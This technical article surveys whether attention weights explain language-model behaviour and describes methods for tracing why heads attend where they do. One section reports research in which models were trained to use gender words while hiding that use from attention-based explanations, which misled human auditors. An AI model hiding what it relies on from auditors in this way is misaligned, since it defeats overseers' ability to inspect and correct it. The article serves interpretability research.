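|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.20 |

The sum is 0.52, so the rating is positive. If we remove A, the most attended sentence, and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1, the sum rises to 0.40 / 0.4 = 1.0 and the rating stays positive. If we remove B instead, the sum falls to −0.08 / 0.7 ≈ −0.11 and the rating changes. Ranking the sentences by gradient would put B first, because the gradient for each weight depends on that sentence's evidence.

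In the real models, removing the most attended item usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But for models that attend to whole sentences, 84% to 90% of texts kept the same decision after either removal. Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another, ranked by attention or by gradient, until the decision changed. In each of the 16 models whose hidden states included context, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Many decisions changed only after most of the items were gone. In models whose hidden states didn't include context, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better.

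The LSTM may be part of the problem, because it can spread the same evidence over many positions. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) tested modified LSTMs that keep the hidden states at different positions from becoming too similar. Removing hidden states in order of attention changed the decision much sooner in these models than in ordinary LSTMs. An ordinary LSTM also changed its decision quickly in question answering, where the answer depends on a few specific words.

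### A fairer test?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the swapped weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text, without using those parameters, so they didn't show that a working model could produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

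They proposed four tests of their own. The simplest replaced the learned weights with equal weights during training and testing. On two sets of news texts, this lowered the F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, by less than 0.01. They dropped both sets because changing the weights can't show much about attention if a model doesn't need attention for the task.

They also trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. The weights differed a lot between models for records without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's extreme alternatives less surprising, but were quite stable for short film reviews (SST).

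For the other two tests, they trained a complete adversary model to imitate the original model's outputs with different attention. For each text, training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where TVD is the distance between the two models' predictions, KL measures how far the adversary's weights α_a are from the original's α_b, and a larger λ favours different weights. They then gave each model's weights to a simple network that reads every word without context, to see whether the highlighted words are useful on their own.

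| F1 score | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, the adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple network on all four tasks, while the adversary's weights were much worse on three of them. Learned attention therefore tends to pick out informative words rather than arbitrary ones.

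But the simple network only tests whether the highlighted words are informative on their own. That doesn't establish faithfulness, because a model can use a position for information that came from other words. The IMDb adversary trained with the same λ itself scored 0.905, as good as the original, though its weights differed from the original's by a JSD of 0.615. Those weights were poor guides to single words, so the adversary presumably predicted well because its hidden states carried information from elsewhere in the review.

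Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that such adversaries should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention. But they found these adversaries harder to obtain than Jain and Wallace's results suggest, and they still consider attention useful for plausible explanations.

People still rely on this argument. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case. The researchers treat the sentences that receive the most attention as a useful partial explanation, and they tested this by removing those sentences and looking for changes in the predictions. This test is more convincing if removing the same number of other sentences changes the predictions less.

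### Attention that hides what a model uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use certain words while giving them hardly any attention. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$R = -\lambda \ln\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in I}\alpha_j\Big)$$

The sum is the total attention on the forbidden words I, such as "he" and "she". The penalty is 0.69λ if they receive half of the attention and 0.01λ if they receive 1%. It affects only the attention weights, so the model can still use the words in other ways.

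One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The researchers removed most female surgeons and male physicians from the data to make gender a useful clue. In another task, the label was the gender of the pronouns. The last column shows models trained with the penalty.

| Task and model | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary training: accuracy / attention on the words | With penalty: accuracy / attention on the words |
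|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, LSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% / 50.3% | 96.4% / 0.08% |
| Gender, model without context | 66.8% | 100% / 99.2% | 99.2% / 0.8% |
| Gender, LSTM | 63.3% | 100% / 96.8% | 100% / almost 0 |
| Sentiment, LSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% / 77.7% | 60.6% / 0.04% |

In the first three rows, the models kept nearly all their accuracy, although they could not have reached it without the forbidden words. Hiding the use of forbidden words was harder in the sentiment task, where they made up the whole film review and left only an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia to attend to.

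An LSTM can pass information about a pronoun to a neighbouring position and attend to that position instead. The model without context can't do this, but it can make the pronoun's vector longer. If attention to the pronoun falls from 99.2% to 0.8%, a vector 124 times as long makes the same contribution. Norm-based measures are meant to reveal this gap between weight and contribution.

Pruthi and colleagues also manipulated BERT. They blocked attention between forbidden and permitted words in every layer, and penalised attention to forbidden words from the special token used for classification. One version of the penalty lowered the average attention over all heads, and another lowered the maximum in case an auditor looked at each head separately. In a human study, the manipulated explanations led participants to believe that a biased occupation model didn't use gender.

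Given these results, a reader who doesn't know how a model was trained can't use a dark column to rule out that the model relies on that word. The results don't show that ordinary training hides anything.

### What carries over to text generators

Most of the models in these experiments differ from GPT-2 or Llama in ways that affect the results. They had one attention layer just before the answer, and its weighted sum was the only path from the text to the output. In a transformer, information also travels through the residual stream, and a weight in an early layer can influence the scores in later ones. BERT is also a transformer, but Pruthi and colleagues used it for classification.

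Text generators also have many more possible answers. Serrano and Smith point out that almost any change might alter a language model's top choice, so a change in that choice would be too coarse a signal.

Alternative weights are also easier to find when fewer outputs have to stay the same. A review of 179 words, the average length in the IMDb data, has 179 weights that sum to 1, so 178 of them can vary freely. Keeping a yes-or-no prediction fixed adds only one condition. A head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers before its output matrix, so keeping its output fixed adds 64 conditions and leaves 178 − 64 = 114 free directions. Texts of up to 65 tokens usually leave no free directions. On longer texts, different weights can give exactly the same head output, although the head's QK circuit might never produce them. *Order in the Court* describes one remedy, proposed by Brunner and colleagues,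 which uses a projection to remove the part of the weights that has no effect.

Changing the attention weights can also harm text generators. When Hayes and colleagues gave heads programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose sharply.

### Many patterns for one bracket task

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason for caution that does concern transformers. It studies bounded Dyck languages, which are strings of correctly nested brackets with a fixed number of bracket types and a maximum depth. The model has to predict which brackets can come next. After "( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")".

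Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer can solve this bracket task without a head that attends to the last open bracket. One might expect such a head because a programmer would use a stack to keep track of the brackets still open. Their main result assumes a two-layer transformer whose first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and depth. The second layer can then solve the task for strings of any length if its attention satisfies a balance condition, which roughly requires the contributions of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket to cancel.

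Suppose "(" contributes the vector v, "[" contributes w and "]" contributes −w. A head that attends only to "(" has a single bright cell in its heatmap row and outputs v. A head that attends equally to all three tokens has a uniform row and outputs (v + w − w)/3 = v/3. Both outputs point in the same direction, so a later step that ignores length can produce the same answer from either.

Wen and colleagues also showed that a single layer's attention can look nearly random while the whole network still works. Ordinary training on the bracket task produced very different patterns too. The theorem shows that a model can solve a task perfectly without a recognisable pattern in any one head. It covers small models and an artificial language, so it doesn't establish that heads in large language models are arbitrary.

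### More attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, took the dispute to text generators. They began by measuring how attention changes with distance in Wikipedia text. With Attn(d) as the average weight on the token d positions back, over all layers and heads, the decline is

$$\mathrm{Degradation}(d) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Attn}(d)}{\mathrm{Attn}(5)}$$

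They also measured entropy in each layer, in nats. OPT-1.3B is an older open model from Meta.

| Model | Layers | Decline at 20 tokens | Decline at 80 tokens | Entropy by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 75.5% | 91.8% | goes up and down, 2.32 in layer 12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 66.7% | 89.7% | 0.91 in layer 3, 2.25 in layer 8, 1.02 in layer 14 |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 57.6% | 81.7% | falls from 3.91 in layer 1 to 0.79 in layer 23 |

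Attention falls steeply over the first 40 to 50 tokens and then levels off. An entropy of 3.91 corresponds to attention split evenly among about 50 tokens, and 0.79 to a split among about two. Dangal and Shakya link slower decline to greater model depth, but we can't confirm this from three models that also differ in size and training.

They acknowledge that the decline is partly arithmetic, because only tokens well into a text have another token 80 positions back, and these later tokens divide their attention among more candidates. They also left out the measurements at a distance of exactly 100 because an attention sink at the start of the text distorted them.

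Dangal and Shakya suspected that punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of" pass information along a sentence. To test this, they replaced these tokens with line breaks and compared the damage with that from replacing the same number of content words. Replacing prepositions did more damage than replacing content words at 16 of 21 distances in OPT, about a third of distances in GPT-2, and none in Llama-3.2-1B. The effects varied by up to a factor of two between repeated runs.

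Their main experiment added a constant to the attention scores of function words and punctuation, in every head and layer:

$$A'_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(s_{ij} + B_j\big), \qquad B_j = \begin{cases}\delta & \text{if token } j \text{ is a function token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At δ = 2, the highest value tried, attention to function tokens rose by 16% in OPT and 24% in Llama-3.2-1B, but predictions didn't improve consistently. The table gives the largest changes in percentage points, though the paper doesn't define exactly what was measured here.

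| Model | Random seeds | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | +0.33, not significant | none reported |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | +2.82 at 15 tokens | −1.53 at 40 tokens |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | no significant effect | no significant effect |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | none reported | −5.03 at 10 tokens |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but doesn't cause it, and that function words matter because of what their hidden states contain. Their evidence doesn't fully support this. The Llama results come from two seeds, and the large loss in Llama-3.2-3B came from a δ of only 0.1, so it may well be noise. The researchers confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens and reported it for two models. Many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where they didn't check whether attention had shifted.

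Even the confirmed shift is suspiciously small. Adding a δ of 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4. If function tokens hold 20% of the attention in a row, this should raise their share to about 65%, more than three times as much. A rise of only 16–24% would make sense if they already held around 80%. The check may instead have averaged over all tokens at that distance. OPT's starting value, 0.0113, matches the average for all tokens five positions back in the first experiment.

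In a separate retrieval test, the models read four made-up facts and had to rank the right name above three others. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5%, while GPT-2 stayed below the chance level of 25%. OPT's attention declines less than Llama's, so one would expect OPT to retrieve better over a long distance. Dangal and Shakya mistakenly present the gap between OPT and Llama as the opposite of what the attention decline would predict. Three models are too few to show that the decline causes the difference, but the result is not evidence against it.

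Increasing every head's attention to function words brought no consistent benefit, but the attention these words normally receive may still be useful. A trained model may already give them about the right amount, and increasing it in every head can disturb heads that were doing something else. Reducing that attention would test more directly whether the model needs it.

### Attention on a false claim

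*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) used attention more cautiously and followed up a correlation with an intervention. Ten open-weight models were asked questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, even if X is false. With "believe", average accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. The models often checked whether X was true and answered that instead. On false claims, responses that did this were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe" and three similar expressions.

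They then measured the share of the last prompt token's attention that went to the claim, averaged over all heads and layers. For false claims, this share was higher before wrong answers than before right ones in all ten models, and the difference was significant in nine. Longer claims can attract more attention because they have more tokens, but the same nine differences remained significant after correcting for length.

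This correlation fits the idea that checking the claim took up some of the models' processing, but it doesn't show that the attention caused the errors. When a model detects a false claim, that might increase attention to the claim and also trigger a fact check, without the attention affecting the answer. An average over all heads also can't show which heads were involved.

To test whether attention to the claim affects the answer, Nguyen and Salim subtracted a constant from the attention scores between the answer tokens and the claim while the model wrote its answer. For each model, they tried four constants on 50 questions and tested the best one on different questions. The last column gives accuracy averaged over true and false claims.

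| Model | Attention on false claims, right answers | Attention on false claims, wrong answers | Accuracy before → after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.016 | 0.022 | 73.9% → 82.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.015 | 0.015 | 40.1% → 37.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.015 | 0.024 | 97.4% → 98.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.054 | 0.071 | 63.2% → 64.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 0.038 | 0.071 | 64.7% → 64.4% |

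Only Llama 3.1 8B clearly improved, with its accuracy on false claims rising from 59% to 71%. When the question was whether the claim was true, where the correct answer for a false claim is no, accuracy on false claims fell only from 83% to 80%, so the model hadn't simply become more likely to answer yes. This is good evidence that attention to the claim contributed to that model's errors.

Gemma 3 27B had almost no room to improve, but the Qwen models had more. Of the ten models, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B had the largest relative difference in attention between right and wrong answers, yet suppression didn't help it at all. One possible reason is that the linear layers in Qwen 3.5 have no softmax scores to lower, so information about the claim could still reach the answer through them. The hidden states of later prompt tokens also still contained any information they had already received from the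 claim. Nguyen and Salim haven't isolated the cause. Blocking these other routes too could show whether the claim still influenced the answer through them.

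## How can one find out why a head attends where it does?

Suppressing a model's attention to a claim can show whether that attention affects the answer, but not why the heads attended to the claim. The heatmap doesn't show the reason either, because many different properties of the attending and attended tokens could produce the same high score. Several recent methods split the score into parts and trace each part to a property of the text.

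### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, introduced QK attribution at the AI company Anthropic. It relies on the score being bilinear, which means that if the hidden states at the query and key positions are both sums, the score is a sum over pairs of their parts. To get such sums, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. It describes the state at the query position q and the key position k as

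$$x_q = \sum_i z_i f_i + b + e_q \qquad\qquad x_k = \sum_j z'_j f_j + b + e_k$$

Here f_i is the direction of feature i, z_i and z′_i are its strengths at the two positions, b is a constant bias, and e is the error, the part that the dictionary fails to capture. Multiplying out the score gives

$$s_{qk} = \sum_i \sum_j z_i\,z'_j\,\frac{f_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K f_j}{\sqrt{d}} \;+\; \text{terms that contain } b \text{ or } e$$

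The fraction doesn't depend on the text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats it as a potential contribution that adds to the score only when both features are active.

Suppose the query position has two active features with strengths 2 and 1, the key position has two with strengths 1.5 and 1, and the fractions are 0.8, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. (All numbers are invented, and the bias and error terms are left out.)

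| Query feature ↓ / Key feature → | name of an aunt or uncle (1.5) | any name (1) |
|---|---|---|
| **an aunt's or uncle's name comes next (2)** | 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| **a name comes next (1)** | 1 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 | 1 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 |

The score is 3.5, and over two thirds of it comes from one pair. Removing the key feature "name of an aunt or uncle" deletes the left column and lowers the score to 0.8.

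### Which heads carried the information

A model has too many heads to explain every score, so Kamath and colleagues first identify the heads that matter for a given output. They use attribution graphs, diagrams in which the nodes are features and the edges show how strongly one feature influenced another. Earlier versions of these graphs treated attention patterns as fixed. They could show that a feature at one token influenced a feature at another, but not which heads carried the influence or why those heads attended there.

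The new graphs give each edge a set of head loadings, one per head. For a source feature at the key position and a target feature at the query position one layer later, the loading of head h is

$$\mathrm{loading}_h = z_{\text{src}}\,z_{\text{tgt}}\,\big(f_{\text{tgt}}^{T}\,W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\,f_{\text{src}}\big)\,A^{h}_{qk}$$

The bracketed term measures how well the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. Suppose the two strengths are 2 and 1. A head with a bracketed term of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.6 has a loading of 0.6. Another head with a bracketed term of 0.02 and an attention weight of 0.95 has a loading of only 0.04, although its heatmap cell is brighter.

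This works only if the two features are in adjacent layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, influence can pass through one of the heads or skip all of them at each layer, so there are at least 13⁴ = 28,561 routes between features four layers apart. Training a dictionary at every layer cuts these routes into single steps, but the influence passing through MLPs is then no longer linear, so those edges may hold only for the prompt being studied.

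### Aunt Sally

Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, writes "Sally". A heatmap of one of the responsible heads would show a bright cell from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". A reader who knows about induction heads would probably conclude that the head attends to whatever followed the current word earlier in the text.

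The attributions suggest that, for the heads with high loadings, the score combined a general preference for names with a more specific preference for names of aunts and uncles. An earlier set of heads had copied information about "Aunt" to the "Sally" position. The heatmaps of these earlier heads would resemble those of previous-token heads, but their scores came mostly from a match between "first name" features on the query side and "title before a name" features on the key side, which a rule based only on position would miss.

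To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings between "Sally" and the second "Aunt", about 3–10% of all heads. They then reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only where these heads computed their attention scores. The OV circuits still received the full information about "Sally", so the result can't be due to the heads having lost the name itself. When the feature was gone, the model stopped copying and predicted generic aunt names instead, which shows that the feature was necessary for the copying.

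Exact matches also affect where a head attends. When a text contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", the model writes "Sue". In this example, a "Mary" feature in the query matched a "token after 'Mary'" feature in the key, and "name of aunt or uncle" features independently matched each other. A heatmap would show both matches as one bright cell.

Other heads match on sound. An article in Transformer Circuits Thread describes a "fuzzy" induction head that attends from the second token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". In an ordinary induction head, the strongest feature pair would be "the current token is X" and "the token after X". Here, the attribution instead shows a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line.

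### A multiple-choice question

Kamath and colleagues also asked Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The prompt ended with an opening bracket, and the model wrote "B".

A heatmap would show that some heads attend from the final bracket to the tokens of option B. This would fit equally well with heads that select the correct answer, prefer the middle option or prefer the latest date. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had already identified a small set of heads and MLPs involved in such questions in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) had used the query-key scores of individual heads to determine which option a model favours.

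In Haiku, the scores came largely from "correct answer" features on the key side. These features interacted with the constant bias on the query side, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in general. The same features also interacted with features for contexts that call for a multiple-choice answer, which makes the tendency stronger.

The researchers then weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and strengthened them on option A or C. This changed the model's answer, as expected if the heads attend to whichever option carries those features. This result is much better evidence than the heatmap because the dates and their order stayed the same. However, the edited tokens ran from the content of one answer to the start of the next answer's content. For option B, this includes the label "(C)", so the test doesn't show exactly which token the heads rely on.

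The explanation also doesn't fully show how the "correct answer" feature is produced. Features for "1945" in the context of the war and for the end of the war in the question seem to produce it, but large error terms hid the details.

### Where QK attribution falls short

A key's attention weight depends on the other keys' scores as well as its own, because the softmax normalizes across all of them. In the invented example, removing one key feature lowered a score from 3.5 to 0.8. If the only other key has a score of 2, the weight falls from 0.82 to 0.23. If the other key has a score of −2, the weight falls only from 0.996 to 0.94. Kamath and colleagues can compute the attributions, including negative ones, for every other key, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

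The features also can't account for the effect of rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which many current models use. RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, and this rotation affects the attention score without being part of the residual stream. If a text mentions two aunts, for example, the model may need to prefer the more recent one. Kamath and colleagues left open how it does this.

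A dictionary also never reconstructs the hidden states perfectly, so part of the score comes from error terms, which have no label. Even the labelled part can be hard to read, because if 100 features are active at each position, the score has 10,000 feature pairs. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) notes that a rule may depend on the balance between many positive and negative pairs, and that the features that matter for a score aren't necessarily the ones the head copies.

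Heads can compensate for each other. When one head stops attending to a token, a head in a later layer may start to attend to it. Kamath and colleagues suspect that this is why they had to edit so many heads in the "Aunt Sally" test. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many edits to get the same effect. An experiment on a single head can therefore find no effect even if that head is normally important.

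People outside Anthropic can now try the method on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the website Neuronpedia shows the strongest feature pairs for this model. The website uses a trained replacement for the attention layers, so any error in the replacement also affects the explanation.

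### Contrastive covariance

Other methods don't need a trained dictionary. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) start with a property that the researcher suspects the head uses and look for the part of the attention score that depends on it.

1. Collect many queries q. For each, take one key k⁺ that matches the query on the property and one key k⁻ that doesn't, and keep everything else as similar as possible.
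2. Average the products of queries and keys for each group, and subtract:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^{+})^{T}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^{-})^{T}\big]$$

3. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits the matrix ΔC into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, and orders the pairs by strength. Keep enough pairs to account for 99% of the matrix's squared size.

Suppose queries and keys have only two numbers. The first is +1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second represents something unrelated. The averages might be

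$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}-1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The unrelated part cancels, and one pair of directions remains, which encodes the category.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single attention heads that they trained on an artificial lookup task with two hidden properties. The method recovered the correct number of directions for both properties as long as the head had enough dimensions to keep them apart. They then took the correct token's key and another token's key and swapped their coordinates along those directions. Swapping both properties moved all the attention to the other token, while swapping random directions had much less effect. In heads with too few dimensions, the properties shared directions and the method could not separate them.

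Researchers studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B that attend to list items in a requested category, such as fruits. Each of five categories needed only one direction. Swapping the keys' coordinates in these five directions moved much, but not all, of the attention from an item in the requested category to another item, so these heads also use information that the method missed.

A harder test used nine objects in nine boxes, with a question such as "Which box is the jam in?" A model can find the box by the word "jam" or by the order in which the objects appear. Order typically took up two or three directions, and the word took up nine or ten. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to a different box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping the same number of random directions had a negligible effect.

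These directions can also be used to divide up an attention score. Lee and colleagues split each query into an order part, a word part and a remainder, and multiplied each part by the keys. In one example, the word part contributed more than the order part, though it also had more directions. If the two sets of directions overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever set the researcher removes first.

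The method's main limitation is that it can find where a head encodes a property, such as order, only if the researcher thought to contrast that property.

### Attention-causal communication

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, start from one bright cell in a heatmap and ask which earlier parts of the model caused it and what those parts wrote into the residual stream. On a poster about the work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, they describe the goal as finding the fewest components and the smallest set of directions without which the head would not have attended to that token.

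They apply SVD to the head's own query and key matrices, which splits every score into a sum:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each pair of directions u_k and v_k acts as a channel with strength σ_k. A GPT-2 head has at most 64 channels, and usually only a few account for most of the preference for a token. Researchers can then trace each channel back to the earlier heads and MLPs that wrote to it.

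To simplify the softmax, they measured a token's relative attention, which is how far its score lies above the average score of the others. In the "powers" row from the worked example, the scores were 2, 0, 1 and 0, so "Data" has a relative attention of 2 − (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1.67. This measure is easy to split up because it is linear, but it does not always match the softmax. "em" has a positive relative attention of 1 − 2/3 = 0.33, although its softmax weight of 0.22 is below an even share of 0.25.

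Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) extended the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* and called the new version ACC++. It uses the real softmax and works in four steps.

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens with a large attention weight.
2. Split the hidden state at one of the two positions into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Combine every component with every channel. For a head in GPT-2's tenth layer, this gives about 118 × 64 ≈ 7,500 candidate signals on each side.
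4. Rank the candidates with integrated gradients, the technique behind LIG, and remove them from the top until the attention weight falls below a threshold.

Repeating this for the earlier heads found in step 4 produces a graph for the whole prompt and requires only one run of the model. ACC++ also builds the RoPE rotation into the hidden states first, so it can account for position.

The main test was indirect object identification, where a model reads an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" and should complete it with "Mary". The table compares the average size of the graphs.

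| Model | Components, original → ACC++ | Connections, original → ACC++ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 → 85 | 639 → 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 → 76 | 354 → 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 → 87 | 7,086 → 215 |

The smaller graphs still contain enough to explain each attention decision by the method's own standard, and they overlap well with graphs from slower methods. But the procedure stops as soon as the weight falls below the threshold, so it can leave out components that contributed in the same way as those it lists. The researchers set that threshold with a rule of thumb.

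As a separate check, Franco and colleagues removed some of the signals while the models were running. This often measurably affected the answers, although the hidden states barely changed (their cosine similarity to the originals stayed near 0.99).

The signals start without labels, so a language model wrote a short description of each from texts where the signal was strong. Another step tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. The test is easy to pass, since even a vague description can succeed, and the lower share in Gemma suggests that larger models may be harder to explain this way. One possible reason is that a channel can mix several features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, note that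 earlier studies had assumed, without sound justification, that channels correspond to features, and investigate when this assumption holds.

The labels also revealed a difference that a heatmap would hide. In GPT-2, head 9 in layer 9 (both counted from 0) attends to the correct name in both of these sentences:

- "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" (Justin)
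- "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" (Kelly)

The same bright cell had a different cause in each sentence. For "Kelly", the head responded to a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", which four earlier heads had written at her name. "Justin" comes first in his pair, so this signal can't identify him, and the head responded instead to more general signals about sentence structure.

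| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| QK attribution | a trained dictionary at every layer | labelled feature pairs behind a score |
| Contrastive covariance | a suspected property and contrasting prompts | the directions that encode this property |
| ACC++ | one prompt and a threshold | the earlier components and channels behind a weight |

### From a pattern to a tested explanation

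One can combine all three methods by observing a pattern, stating a hypothesis, attributing the score and then intervening. It helps to write down the hypothesis before computing the attributions, because a list of thousands of feature pairs will usually contain some that fit almost any hypothesis.

In another experiment, Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether the color of a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes". When they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". They hypothesized that the model first recalls the color of bananas and then compares it with the color in the question.

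The attributions didn't clearly support this. Some heads attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched, and others when they didn't. In the first group, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the score and "red" and "banana" lowered it. In the second group, the effects were reversed. The heads seemed to check the match directly, without the model first working out the right color.

For the intervention, the researchers kept the sentence about the yellow banana but strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads. The heads that respond to a match attended less to "banana", the heads that respond to a mismatch attended more, and the model's answer changed to "No".

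Such an edit should be compared with an equally large edit in a random direction, as Lee and colleagues did, because any large change can disturb a model. If editing one head has no effect, the test is worth repeating with the other heads' attention patterns frozen, in case a later head has compensated.

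## Does a head do the same thing on all text?

Many heads do different things on different texts, so an explanation tested on one prompt may fail on another. Kamath and colleagues labelled Haiku's heads by their role in the prompt they were studying, and said they didn't generally expect a head to have only that role. Checking a label requires looking at the head on a large and varied sample of text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that Anthropic built for this purpose and use it to study four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

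### The views in HeadVis

A user starts with a scatter plot where each dot is a head. The axes and colours can show the layer or a measure such as entropy or induction score. HeadVis computes the induction score on ordinary text instead of repeated random tokens. Heads at the edge of the plot are a good place to begin.

Selecting a head opens a set of example texts, with each token coloured by the largest weight in its row. Pointing at a token shows where it attends. The released code, Anthropic's *headvis*, sorts the examples into ten levels from strongest to weakest attention, so a user can also check what the head does when its attention is weaker. The code skips the first row and first column when finding the largest weights, because an attention sink on the first token would otherwise make almost any text a top example.

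| View | What it displays |
|---|---|
| Top tokens | the query and key tokens with the highest average attention weight |
| PCA | the head's queries, keys and outputs for token pairs where the output is large |
| Custom text | attention on any sentence the user types |
| Feature attributions | the feature pairs behind a score, and the features the head copies |
| Head ranking | all heads, ordered by their weight on one chosen pair of tokens |

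The public version has fewer functions. It displays precomputed results, and anyone who wants to enter sentences has to complete the server code for their own model. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the website Neuronpedia now hosts HeadVis pages for over 36,000 heads in 37 models. They count 192 heads in Qwen3.5-0.8B. If this model has three linear-attention layers for every softmax-attention layer, like the rest of its family, only 48 of those heads have ordinary attention weights.

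### Rhymes and years

In the rhyming head from the previous section, which links "gleam" to "dream", only the matching is fuzzy. The "-ea" feature in the query pairs with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies as in literal induction, reading "the current token is a line break" and writing "say a line break". Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, match "aunt" with "uncle", or match the first item of one list with the first item of another. Literal copying is more common in early layers and fuzzy matching in middle layers. The induction score counts only identical tokens, so a search that uses it can miss the fuzzy heads.

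Another head had a label from earlier research on how Haiku breaks lines. It attends from one line break to the previous one and helps to compute the width of the line. The example texts revealed two more functions:

- Haiku's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the last three digits to the "1".
- The tokenizer also splits long words, and the head attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

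Together with line breaks, these account for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at. PCA of the head's queries, keys and outputs separated the three functions into clusters. That supports the reading, though the directions that separate the clusters may have little effect on the attention scores.

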